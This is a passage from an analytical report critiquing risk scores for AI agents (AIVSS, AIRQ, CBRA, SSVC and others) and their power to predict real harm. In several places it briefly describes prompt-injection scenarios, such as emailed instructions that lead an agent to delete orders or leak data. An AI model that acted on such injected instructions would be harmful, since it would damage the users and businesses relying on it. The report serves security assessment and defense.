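where $C$ is the CVSS base score and $F$ is the sum of the ten factors. The threat multiplier $T$ is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default) and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor $M$ is 1 for weak or no mitigation (the default), 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

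In OWASP's tool-misuse example, an attacker types malicious instructions into a public agent, which uses its coding tools to infect internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, which is 0.6 below the maximum of 10, and the factors add up to 9. The agent's abilities therefore add 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52 to the score, for a total of 9.92, which rounds to 9.9.

### Testing the formula

Without mitigation, the formula is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10:

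$$\text{AIVSS} = (1 - k)\,C + 10k, \qquad k = \frac{F \times T}{10}$$

In the tool-misuse example, $k$ is 0.873, so the flaw's own severity has a weight of 12.7%. With the same factors, any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or higher would be rated critical. The table applies the formula to four CVSS scores, including Vikunja's 2.1 and Vibe-Trading's 8.7, with invented factor sums and the default threat multiplier.

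| CVSS score | Factor sum 3 | Factor sum 9 | Factor sum 9, strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (low) | 4.4 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 5.0 (medium) | 6.5 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| 8.7 (high) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| 9.4 (critical) | 9.6 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

The formula separates flaws reasonably well when the factor sum is low, but the sums in OWASP's ten worked examples range from 6.5 to 9.5. The CVSS scores in those examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, but the final scores are critical for seven and high for the other three.

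Strong mitigation lowers the tool-misuse score from 9.9 to 6.6, well below the flaw's CVSS score of 9.4, although OWASP describes CVSS as the "baseline risk floor". The multiplier of 0.67 applies to the whole score, so no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, and all ten examples would become medium. A partly mitigated flaw can't score above 8.3, so it can't be critical. The assessor's choice between three grades of mitigation can therefore affect the score more than anything else in the formula. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to revise it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

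The equal weights can rank a less dangerous agent above a more dangerous one. Suppose one agent acts alone in production with powerful tools and plain-language prompts, and its results vary a little. It scores 1 on three factors and 0.5 on a fourth, for a sum of 3.5. Another agent can only read, and a person approves everything it does, but it has a long memory, works with many other agents and is hard to trace. Its sum could easily be 6.5. If each has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, the first gets 6.7 (medium) and the second gets 8.2 (high).

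None of the ten factors covers who can reach the agent. Reachability affects the score only through CVSS, which has little weight when the factor sum is high. In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee with high privileges corrupts the database that a public relations agent relies on. Only a few employees could carry out this attack, but it scores 8.9, just short of critical.

An AIVSS score can count potential impact twice. OWASP tells assessors to base the CVSS rating for subsequent systems on everything the agent can reach through its tools and through other agents. The AIVSS factors for tools, identity and multi-agent work then count much of the same access again.

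OWASP's own examples suggest that the scheme is hard to apply consistently. In one, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and the factors describe the criminal's agent instead of one the company runs. In another, an attacker slowly steers an online assistant towards wrong answers. This example produces OWASP's most striking result, a CVSS score of 2.1 that becomes an AIVSS score of 7.1. OWASP rates user interaction as "active" because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but FIRST counts only people other than the attacker, so the value should be "none" and the CVSS score should be higher. The tool-misuse example appears to contain the same mistake. With user interaction set to "none", all eleven of its metrics would have their most severe values and its CVSS score would be 10.0, so the agent's abilities could not raise it further.

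### OWASP's defence

OWASP treats AIVSS scores as ordinal and tells users to compare severity bands and never to average scores. Scores of 9.4 and 9.7 are therefore equivalent, but 6.8 and 7.2 are meaningfully different because the first is medium and the second is high. AIVSS deliberately ranks flaws in a different order from CVSS. When a minor flaw gets a high score, OWASP takes this as a sign that the agent's set-up is the main problem, and advises restricting its autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw.

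That advice is sound, and it fits the OpenClaw booking example, where limits on outgoing messages lowered the risk. Reading by band also removes the false precision. But seven of the ten examples are critical, so the bands do little to rank them. A city losing its water supply (9.2) and an agent keeping an old administrator password (9.7) would have equal priority.

The warning also applies only to the formula's result. The formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the difference, which makes sense only if the distances between CVSS scores are meaningful. Suppose attackers are using two flaws. Flaw A has a CVSS score of 6.0 and a factor sum of 2, and flaw B has a CVSS score of 4.0 and a factor sum of 5. The formula gives A 6.8 and B 7.0, which puts B in the higher band. If FIRST had assigned 3.0 instead of 4.0 to B's position in the CVSS ranking, without changing the order of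 the flaws, the formula would give B 6.5 and rank it below A.

### Decision trees

OWASP is also drafting a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for agents, to be used alongside AIVSS. SSVC involves no arithmetic. The assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions, and the answers lead through a tree to a decision about how urgently to act. The questions can come from existing systems. For example, in *User Interaction*, CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that maintains SSVC, offers the CVSS metric of that name as a ready-made question with the same three answers.

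CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, asks whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control of the flawed software. Each organisation answers a fourth question about how much its work and the public depend on the affected system. The answers lead through the tree to one of four decisions, from tracking the flaw to acting at once.

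Common Weakness Enumeration includes CISA's answers to the first three questions. The flaws in Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha both score 8.7 on CVSS and give attackers total control, but CISA had found a public demonstration of an attack only for LangAlpha. An organisation can take that difference into account without deciding how many points it is worth.

A tree can also let one answer override the others, which equal weights can't do. A company could decide that if only named staff can write to anything the agent reads, the fix can wait for the next scheduled update, regardless of the other answers. If strangers can write to it and the harm is irreversible, the company could require a fix the same day. But somebody has to choose an outcome for every branch, and three questions with three answers each produce 27 branches. Many flaws will also tie, because there are only a few possible outcomes.

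The answers are still judgements, and standard questions may not suit agents. CISA marked only one of nine entries from October and November 2026 as automatable. That entry is for a flaw in an installer for building-control software. Exploiting it requires high privileges on the machine, and it looks more like an ordinary software flaw than a prompt injection. CISA marked Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha as not automatable, even though one planted web page could affect every vulnerable agent that reads it. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also found that SSVC was one of the systems that barely distinguished between types of attack.

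### Agents with no catalogued flaw

CVSS, AIVSS and SSVC all need a flaw to rate. A stranger could get the online shop's combined agent to delete every order by emailing it, but the agent may have no flaw, because its software works as designed. In that case it would have no CVSS score. Agents that companies build for themselves also rarely appear in public catalogues.

A flaw also gets a catalogue entry only if someone reports it. According to Common Weakness Enumeration, the LangAlpha flaw comes from tools that run commands with neither a list of permitted commands nor a person's approval. Many other agents probably have the same design but no entry. Ranking agents by their worst catalogued flaw would put those agents below LangAlpha, and might put a heavily studied agent such as OpenClaw above a more dangerous one that nobody has examined.

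Entering a CVSS score of 0 in the AIVSS formula doesn't solve this. With the default settings, the result is the factor sum multiplied by 0.97, regardless of who can reach the agent. An agent with a sum of 9 scores 8.7.

An assessor could instead treat susceptibility to injection as a standing flaw and make up a CVSS rating for it. OWASP does something similar in its examples, which are invented scenarios for ten general risks. An assessor who followed them would have ten scores for one agent, each based on a guess about the flaw. OWASP gives no formula for combining the scores. A committee is to rate the agent high, moderate or low overall, using the scores and its own judgement.

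## Scores that rate a whole agent: AIRQ and its alternatives

Schemes that rate a whole agent don't need a catalogued flaw to start from. The largest exercise of this kind is the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ). Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, used it in June 2026 to rate 100 products, from coding tools to voice agents that take customers' calls. All three are from Adversa AI, a security vendor. They describe the project as independent and credit contributors from NIST, OWASP, Cisco and CrowdStrike, but the credits don't mean those organisations endorse the scores.

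### Three axes and a formula

AIRQ rates each agent on three axes.

| Axis | Scale | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface, $A$ | 1 to 10 | Tool execution 15%; external data 14%; user input 12%; memory and orchestration 10% each; reasoning, planning, other agents and configuration 8% each; output processing 7% |
| Blast radius, $B$ | 1 to 10 | Code execution and network access 20% each; files, credentials, autonomous action and deployment access 15% each |
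| Defense controls, $D$ | 0 to 15 | Input filtering, isolation, action controls, output filtering and monitoring, up to 3 points each |

Adversa AI publishes the full method. Raters grade each factor in $A$ and $B$ from 0 to 4. For code execution, a shell confined to one working folder gets 2, and a shell with administrator rights gets 4. Published attacks on the product add up to 2 points to a factor in $A$, with a ceiling of 5. The grades describe the product's default settings, so a sandbox that customers have to switch on earns nothing. The three axes then go into one formula:

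$$\text{AIRQ} = B \times \frac{A \times D/7 + 5}{A + 5}$$

A higher score counts as better, the reverse of CVSS and AIVSS. The formula is easier to follow when rearranged:

$$\text{AIRQ} = B \times \left[\, w \times \frac{D}{7} + (1 - w) \right], \qquad w = \frac{A}{A + 5}$$

The part in brackets is a weighted average of $D/7$ and 1. A larger attack surface gives the defenses more weight. When $D$ is 7, which Adversa AI considers adequate, this average equals 1 whatever $A$ is, and the score is $B$.

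Adversa AI's *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks* applies this to OpenAI's browser agent, which can also use a terminal and connect to a user's Gmail and Google Drive. Nine of the ten attack surface factors get 2 and memory gets 1. Their weighted average is 1.9 out of 5, or 3.80 on the ten-point scale. But the agent meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, and AIRQ gives every such agent an $A$ of at least 4.8. Five blast radius factors get 2 and deployment access gets 1, which makes $B$ 4.63. Output filtering gets 1 and the other four defenses get 2, so $D$ is 9. The result is

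$$4.63 \times \frac{4.8 \times 9/7 + 5}{4.8 + 5} = 4.63 \times 1.14 = 5.28$$

This matches the headline score, but the profile's text twice gives the composite as 3.78. The text also gives a blast radius of 7 as the requirement for the agent to count as "Fortified", although the published method applies the threshold of 7 to $D$. AI systems research, write and check these profiles, and people review whatever the checks flag and approve the final set.

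### Results for 100 agents

AIRQ sorts agents into four quadrants by attack surface and defenses.

| Quadrant | Attack surface | Defenses | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Below 7 | 40% |
| Tight Operators | Below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Humble Providers | Below 5 | Below 7 | 16% |
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |

Neelou and colleagues report that 98% of the agents have the lethal trifecta. They also find that the most powerful classes have the weakest protection. Of the ten classes, coding agents and computer agents (which control a whole desktop) have the largest attack surfaces, the largest blast radii and the lowest defense scores. No computer agent earned any points for output filtering. Work copilots, which are built into office software, and agents that run fixed business processes are among the best defended, mostly because they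 inherit permissions and approval steps from older enterprise products.

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) ranks coding agents eighth of ten for defense, which is inconsistent with their being in the bottom two, though both place them near the bottom. This finding is also more robust than the composite score, because a class that is worse than the others on all three axes stays worse however the axes are weighted.

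Much of the protection that agents have comes from monitoring. Of the agents scored, 37% do well on monitoring but poorly on the four defenses that could prevent or limit harm. Separately, 38% of the agents can complete an irreversible action before monitoring could plausibly respond.

The report found that 83% of defense credits have no public evidence behind them. Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that independent verification means evidence from public sources instead of confidential vendor documents. The 83% is therefore the share of credits that buyers cannot check. Some of those defenses may work well, but nobody outside the vendor can tell which.

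### Higher scores for more dangerous agents

The score rises with blast radius, so it misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of safety. Suppose two agents each have an attack surface of 5 and no defenses, which makes the bracketed part of the formula 0.5. If one has a blast radius of 2, it scores 1.0, which Adversa AI's recommended bands label "critical risk". If the other has a blast radius of 8, it scores 4.0, or "medium risk", although a hijacker could do far more damage with it.

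Adversa AI's own reference cases also score in the wrong order. Its example of near-minimum risk is a code-completion tool with no shell, no web access and no ability to write files. If the tool gets 1 for both attack surface and blast radius, it scores only 1.19 even with perfect defenses, which is deep in the critical band. The example of the maximum risk observed is an open-source agent with full access to its machine, hundreds of known malicious add-ons and no defenses. With 10 on both axes, it scores 3.33, which is "high risk", one band better than the code-completion tool.

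Adversa AI's answer is that the score expresses "AI Risk Appetite", or how much capability an organisation can take on when the defenses match it, and that the formula is designed to penalise agents that can do little, even well-defended ones. On that reading, 1.19 means that the tool can do little, and a buyer who wants the most capable agent with reasonable protection might find the score useful. But "critical risk" is then the wrong label for it. Neelou and colleagues also recommend using the score to rank agents and set thresholds, and a security team that did so could spend its time on harmless tools while more dangerous ones passed.

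The formula can also give an agent a worse rating when its blast radius shrinks, even though Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to prefer a small one. If OpenAI removed ChatGPT Agent's ability to run code, the agent's blast radius would fall from 4.63 to 3.63 and its score from 5.28 to 4.14, moving it from "low risk" to "medium risk".

When $D$ is above 7, a larger attack surface raises the score, so finding security flaws in an agent can improve its rating. Suppose researchers found serious flaws in all ten of ChatGPT Agent's attack surface factors, each adding the full 2 points. Its $A$ would rise to 7.8 and its score to 5.44, making it a Fortified Leader. The raters would probably mark down its defenses as well, and losing one point of $D$ would bring the score to 5.03. But that correction depends on the raters, because the formula alone would raise the score.

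The composite score and the quadrants can also conflict, as Neelou and colleagues acknowledge. An agent with 8 for attack surface, 8 for blast radius and 6 for defenses is an Exposed Giant, the group they would fix first, yet its composite score is 7.30, or "minimal risk". To rank agents by possible harm, a team would do better to ignore the composite and sort by blast radius, then compare attack surface and defenses among agents with similar blast radius scores.

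### Half the agents just below a line

The trifecta minimum leaves nearly half of the agents with almost the same score on the attack surface axis. Tight Operators and Humble Providers make up 49% of the 100 agents, and all of them have an $A$ below 5. If 98% of all agents have the trifecta, at most two of those 49 can score below the minimum of 4.8, so at least 47 must lie between 4.8 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

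This assumes that the report and the method define the trifecta the same way, and they may not. In the method, the third condition is any default channel that can send data outside. The report's summary calls it "outbound action", and the passage that gives the 98% calls it the ability to execute tools. An agent can run tools without being able to send data out, so the minimum may apply to fewer than 98 agents. Still, ChatGPT Agent scores exactly 4.8, and Neelou and colleagues mention several infrastructure tools that the minimum leaves just below the threshold. The crowding is probably real, even if the exact number isn't 47.

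The headline result depends on where the attack surface cutoff falls. Neelou and colleagues conclude that only 11% of agents are both capable and well defended. But 44% have a defense score of 7 or more, and three-quarters of those miss the top quadrant because their attack surface score is below 5. If the cutoff were 4.8, and the 98% figure uses the method's definition, Fortified Leaders would make up 42% to 44% of agents, and Exposed Giants would rise to between 54% and 56%.

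Adversa AI says that it derived both thresholds from the scoring rules and did not fit them to produce a particular spread of agents. Thresholds chosen this way can still separate nearly identical agents. A reviewer writes a note for any agent within 0.3 of the attack surface threshold, which would include roughly half of the agents, but the note does not change the score.

The minimum also hides differences between agents. Adversa AI adds no points for published attacks to ChatGPT Agent's factors because the attacks aren't in a formal vulnerability registry, although the method allows 1 point for a demonstration by researchers. The profile cites demonstrated attacks under four factors. Adding a point to each would raise the unadjusted attack surface from 3.80 to 4.76, and the published figure would stay at 4.8. (Some of that research concerned ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, so the raters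 may have had grounds to leave it out.)

### One control on three axes

The same safeguard can affect all three axes. Raters score an attack surface factor as 1 instead of 3 if strong controls protect it. They lower the blast radius grade if the agent has a sandbox, an approval step or a list of permitted sites. Each of these safeguards also earns points for defense.

Because the score rises with $B$, these effects can work against each other. Suppose OpenAI limited ChatGPT Agent by default to a list of approved sites and published enough about its sandbox to earn full marks for isolation. The network grade would fall from 2 to 1, lowering $B$ to 4.13, and $D$ would rise to 10. If $A$ stayed at its minimum, the score would fall from 5.28 to 5.00, even though the agent had become safer in every respect that AIRQ measures.

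The overlap also makes the link between power and weak defense look stronger than it is. Good controls lower an agent's scores for attack surface and blast radius and raise its defense score, so some of the negative relationship comes from the grading. The grading can't explain all of it, because the computer agents' zeros for output filtering don't depend on the other axes.

Neelou and colleagues also report that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, and call it the best single predictor of risk. But code execution is 20% of the blast radius score. If all six factors varied equally and independently, code execution alone would account for 24% of the variation. A shell also usually gives an agent access to files and saved credentials, which are another 30% of the score. The 76% mostly reflects how these grades move together, and it doesn't come from measured damage.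 Asking first whether an agent can run code is still good advice.

Adversa AI replies that a shell can properly appear in both of the first two axes, because $A$ measures how easily an attacker can reach a capability and $B$ measures how much damage the capability allows. That distinction is reasonable, but the two scores can still be closely related, and the reply doesn't address the controls that count a third time under defense.

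### Evidence and judgement

A defense gets at most 3 points with public evidence, 2 with the vendor's technical documentation and 1 if the raters can only infer it from the product's design. A vendor that publishes nothing can't get above 5 out of 15, however good its protections are, while one that publishes detailed documents but allows no outside testing can get 10, which is above the threshold of 7. The axis therefore measures openness along with security. Adversa AI says this is intentional, since it puts the burden of proof on vendors. A stricter rule limits action controls to at most 1 point if users can skip the approval step with a single setting or click.

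Adversa AI also acknowledges that the weights reflect "an editorial judgment" about which factors matter, that two raters may grade the same agent differently, and that the grades for input and output filtering are the least certain. It doesn't say how much raters differ, but even one point less for defense would lower ChatGPT Agent's score to 4.95 and put it in the medium band.

AIRQ also rates the product, not the deployment. An agent has the same published profile whether a company uses it to read public email or to search an internal wiki. Neelou and colleagues advise scoring each agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has set it up. They found that the gap between two builds of one platform can be wider than the gap between whole classes. A company that follows this advice will get more from the list of factors than from the published scores. It would still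 have to find the takeover rate elsewhere, because AIRQ uses a measured rate only as evidence for the input filtering grade.

### CBRA and the worst case

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, takes a simpler approach. Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) asks what the worst outcome would be if an AI system made a mistake or someone misused it. Its formula has four factors:

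$$\text{risk} = \text{criticality} \times \text{autonomy} \times \text{permission} \times \text{impact}$$

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system, and autonomy is how far it can act without approval. Permission covers what it can read, change, run or delegate, and impact is the most harm that one bad event could plausibly do. A tool that suggests marketing text gets 1 on all four, for a score of 1.

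The paper's other worked example is an agent that can change access rules in a live system. Its grades are 3, 2, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, but the paper gives the score as 48. No four grades from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The text mentions a five-point scale, while the scoring table has only three grades, so the 48 may be left over from an earlier version. The same figure appeared in Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview published two weeks earlier. With three grades, possible scores run from 1 to 81, and CSA gives no cut-offs between low, medium and high risk. An organisation has to set its own or compare its system with CSA's examples.

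The tiers determine how many of the roughly 240 safeguards in CSA's AI Controls Matrix a system needs, from a basic set for low-risk systems to nearly all of them for high-risk ones. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says a council of corporate security chiefs developed the method so that companies could match their spending on oversight to their exposure.

CBRA has no factor for reachability. If an agent that deletes orders for staff also began to read public email, none of CBRA's four grades would have to change. CSA defends the focus on consequences by comparing agents to industrial control systems, where threats keep changing but the possible damage stays much the same. The argument is fair, especially since the number of attacks on an agent is so hard to estimate. Focusing on consequences works for deciding which systems deserve an expensive review, but it doesn't help a team choose between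 two agents that could do equal damage when strangers can write to only one of them.

The omission matters in one of CSA's examples, which treats an agent that sorts an inbox and drafts replies as low risk if it is tightly sandboxed, because the user would notice a bad draft. This is true of honest mistakes, but a stranger's email could also make the agent leak data through the address of an image, as in the EchoLeak attack, without producing a bad draft. The low rating is safe only if the sandbox blocks this kind of leak, which the four factors don't directly cover.

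The factors also overlap. CSA defines impact as the harm that is possible given the system's permissions and autonomy, so narrowing the permissions can lower two grades at once. For the agent that changes access rules, cutting permission from 3 to 2 would reduce the score from 54 to 36. If impact also fell to 2, the score would be 24. The grades are ordinal, so halving the score does not necessarily halve the risk, although CSA presents the large reductions from small improvements as an advantage. Its advice to keep all four grades alongside the total is more useful, because two systems with the same score can need quite different fixes.

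### The materiality score

Narayanan and Nagaraj's score for agents in banks has a narrower purpose. It determines how much testing an agent must pass before it may run. The score is 60% of the product of impact and autonomy plus 40% of a capped tool total, with a maximum of 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Tier 1 agents must pass prompt-injection tests, tests of extreme values in their tool calls and a check based on at least 500 samples of their reasoning. Tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs.

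The tiers depend heavily on autonomy. A trading agent with maximum impact (10) and full autonomy (5) scores at least 30, which always puts it in Tier 1. If someone reviews its logs once a day, its autonomy drops to 3. Its score is then 18 plus at most 8 for its tools, so it stays in Tier 2 even if it can still execute irreversible trades. But a daily review doesn't stop a trade, and a hijacker could do the same damage before the first review.

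At the other end, Narayanan and Nagaraj's benchmark gives an impact of 1 to an agent that only retrieves information. Such an agent can score at most 11, well inside Tier 3, even if it retrieves customers' account records. The business owner could assign a higher impact, and a senior risk officer has to countersign the grade. But an owner who followed the benchmark could deploy an agent with access to valuable data without the prompt-injection tests that Tier 1 requires.

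### Inventories, tiers and model tests

Several other schemes help with parts of the problem. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a machine-readable inventory of what an agent may do, with a score from 0 to 100. The score has six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory, and weak governance (such as missing logs or approval steps). They applied it to 13 open-source agents. AutoGPT scored highest at 71.0 and was the only one in the high band. None fell in the low or critical bands, so the bands did little to separate the other 12.

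A second scoring rule ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend entirely on one formula, but the comparison doesn't test either rule against actual harm. The inventory may be more useful for spotting changes. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software correctly identified the type of every change. An organisation could use this to catch an agent that has gained powers since its last review, if it keeps the records accurate.

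*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is for agents that an organisation builds itself. It grades twelve dimensions in three tiers, including the routes by which data can leave, which CBRA does not score separately. *AURA* (2025) scores each action in its context and combines the results into a "gamma" score. It can therefore score an agent's request to read a calendar differently from the same agent's request to send a payment, and an organisation could use it to decide which actions need approval. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) scores 29 groups of weaknesses in AI systems, drawn from more than 1,200 recorded incidents. Because it scores weaknesses rather than whole agents, it is closer to AIVSS than to AIRQ.

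CSA has a second scheme, RiskRubric, which began in 2025 as a set of grades for models. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, announced that it would expand to agents and MCP servers, with a new platform planned for the third quarter of 2026. Security counts for 20% of the total score, and transparency, reliability, privacy, safety and "excessive agency" count for 16% each. Several organisations will run their own tests under shared rules, and a confidence index will show how many of them contributed to a score. This is an advantage over relying on a single group of raters. But the total score measures general trustworthiness, so good documentation can partly offset poor resistance to attack.

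The security company Snyk starts from measured attacks. Hofer, Fischer and Baader (2026), in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, place a model in four standard roles: chatbot, coding agent, HR agent and personal assistant. An automated attacker then tries to make it do specific harmful things, revising each attempt after seeing how the model responded. For each attacker goal the score is

$$\text{risk} = 1000 \times \min(2.5 \times s,\ 1) \times \frac{\text{impact}}{9}$$

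rounded up, where $s$ is the share of attacks that succeed and impact runs from 0 to 9. A goal with the highest impact and a 10% success rate scores 250. One with an impact of 2 scores 223 even if every attack succeeds. Success rates above 40% all count the same, because Hofer and colleagues reason that an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

In August 2026 the overall scores, for which lower is better, ranged from 83 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 316 for the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. Terra's overall score is lower than any of its four role scores, which range from 91 as an HR agent to 152 as a chatbot. This is possible because Hofer and colleagues calculate the overall score by type of harm instead of averaging the roles. A company that uses Terra as a coding agent should look at the coding score of 100 and the separate scores for injected instructions, since the total includes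 bias, copyright and harmful answers to a user's own requests. Hofer and colleagues call any single number a lower bound, because a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

### The question behind each score

Two changes to an agent show how these scores differ. In the first, an agent that used to read only internal files starts reading public email, which makes it easier to attack. In the second, it loses the right to publish code, which limits the damage it can do.

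| Scheme | Question it answers | Starts reading public email | Can no longer publish code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRQ composite | How much power does this product offer, given its default protections? | Worse if $D$ is below 7, better if above | Worse |
| CBRA | How bad is the worst case, and how many safeguards does it call for? | No change | Better |
| Materiality score | How much testing must a bank's agent pass? | Up to 0.4 points worse, for a new read-only tool | Better |
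| AgentRiskBOM | What may this agent do, and has that changed? | Worse | Better, if publishing was its riskiest tool |
| Snyk model risk | How well does this model resist attack in standard roles? | No change | No change |

The AIRQ row describes the formula, and the trifecta minimum may hide the first change. Of the five scores, only AgentRiskBOM and the materiality score can move in the right direction for both changes. The first change barely moves the materiality score, because the inbox counts as one more read-only tool, regardless of who can write to it.

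None of the five formulas has a term for the paths from sources to tools. The online shop's combined and split designs have the same sources and tools, so an assessor who graded the system as a whole could easily give both the same score. Grading each model separately would help only if the assessor had already noticed that, in the split design, emails never reach the model that deletes orders.

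## How well the scores predict real harm

A security team that fixes its worst-scoring agents first is relying on the scores to be accurate. There are three ways to check. Two assessors who score the same agent separately should get similar results. The ranking should stay about the same under reasonable changes to the weights. Most importantly, agents with bad scores should later have more incidents, or more expensive ones, than agents with good scores.

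Neelou and colleagues do not report checking AIRQ scores against real harm. Dutta and Moharir partly tested their weights by ranking 13 agents under two different rules, but they had no data on harm. Researchers have studied scores for ordinary software flaws for much longer, and their results give some idea of what to expect from agent scores.

### Agreement between assessors

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each rate four flaws from a set of eight using version 3.1. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if the answers are no more alike than random ones.

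| Metric | Flaw | Most common answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | Required, 58% | 0.02 |
| User interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | Required, 76% | 0.25 |
| Attack vector | Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Attack vector | Malicious content in Google Chrome | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Scope | Five different flaws | Unchanged, about 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

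In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves malicious code on a website, and the code runs when somebody visits the page. This is the flaw in the study most like a hidden instruction on a web page. The raters split 58% to 42% on whether the victim's visit counts as user interaction, which it does in the official CVSS examples. About 40% of raters got the attack vector wrong for the Acrobat flaw, which raises the same question about attack vector as an agent that opens a saved attachment.

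Scope records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the flawed component. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people about it, "you get 10 coin tosses". CVSS 4.0 replaced scope with separate ratings for subsequent systems, so newer scores may be more consistent.

The study probably overstates disagreement across CVSS as a whole, because Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that experts had already called troublesome. But in an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which they cite, most of the security flaws were chosen at random, and 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the official one.

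People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity band for at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) were in a different band.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring scored more accurately, but about 30% of scorers had never read them.

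Agent scores depend on vaguer judgements than these, such as how opaque an agent is or how well a vendor filters its inputs. When Sufi reviewed draft grades for how reversible agents' tool calls are, only about half of the final ratings matched the draft. A proper test of how consistent such judgements are would take little effort and would not require waiting for an incident. A dozen assessors could score the same 30 deployments independently, then score some of them again a few months later.

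### Two agents that swap places

Suppose a scheme grades exposure and impact from 0 to 10 and takes a weighted average. An inbox assistant gets 9 for exposure and 4 for impact, while a deployment agent gets 4 and 8.

| Weight on exposure | Weight on impact | Inbox assistant | Deployment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 60% | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Moving ten percentage points of weight reverses the order, and few people could defend one of these weightings against the other. The order changes when the weight on exposure is

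$$w^* = \frac{\Delta_I}{\Delta_E + \Delta_I} = \frac{4}{5 + 4} \approx 44\%$$

where $\Delta_E$ is the inbox assistant's lead on exposure and $\Delta_I$ is the deployment agent's lead on impact.

The ranking of many pairs is less sensitive to the choice of weights than the ranking of this one. An agent that is worse on both factors ranks worse whatever the weights, just as it does however the grades are numbered. If any exposure weight from 40% to 60% seems reasonable, two agents can swap places only when the larger of the gaps between their scores on the two factors is no more than 1.5 times the smaller. An assessor can recalculate the ranking at both ends of the range and treat the pairs that swap as tied.

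### Whether severe flaws get exploited

A score can pass both of those tests and still fail to predict harm. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?*, Allodi and Massacci (2013) tested CVSS with a case-control design, which medical researchers use to compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. The cases were flaws that attackers had exploited, according to records from the security company Symantec. For one comparison, the researchers sampled flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database to match the exploited flaws' mix of CVSS sub-scores.

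| CVSS score | Exploited | Not exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 48 | 912 | 5.0% |
| Low | 4 | 285 | 1.4% |

Flaws with a medium or high score were 3.6 times as likely to be exploited as those with a low one, and they included 48 of the 52 exploited flaws. But 76% of the unexploited flaws also scored medium or high. A team that patched every flaw scored above "low" would have fixed 20 flaws for each one that attackers exploited, compared with 24 if it had chosen flaws at random from the same sample.

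Allodi and Massacci also looked at 103 flaws from exploit kits, the packaged attack tools that criminals sell, and found that attackers had used 78 of them (76%). A flaw's presence in a kit was therefore a far better predictor of attack than its severity. For agents, the nearest equivalent may be evidence that attackers are sharing an injection that works on a particular product.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses this kind of evidence. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) estimated the chance that attackers would use a flaw within a year of its disclosure. FIRST, which also owns CVSS, now publishes a daily estimate for the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs include the flaw's age, its vendor, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and any public attack code. A machine-learning model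 sets the weight of each input using data on past attacks.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes the third version of EPSS, which its designers built from 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts. They compared it with CVSS on coverage and efficiency, as defined in *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025). Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a team's rule selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. EPSS did better than CVSS on both measures, though this comparison comes from the people who built it. In Allodi and Massacci's sample, patching everything above "low" had 92% coverage and 5% efficiency.

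EPSS predicts only whether somebody will attack. It leaves out the damage an attack would do and any local defences. It therefore corresponds most closely to $n$, the number of hostile items, and is little help in estimating the takeover rate or the loss.

### The records an agent score would need

EPSS gets its data on attacks from network sensors, intrusion detection systems and decoy machines, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026). Decoy agents with fake inboxes and fake customer records could collect similar data on prompt injection, and operators could add the hostile text their filters catch.

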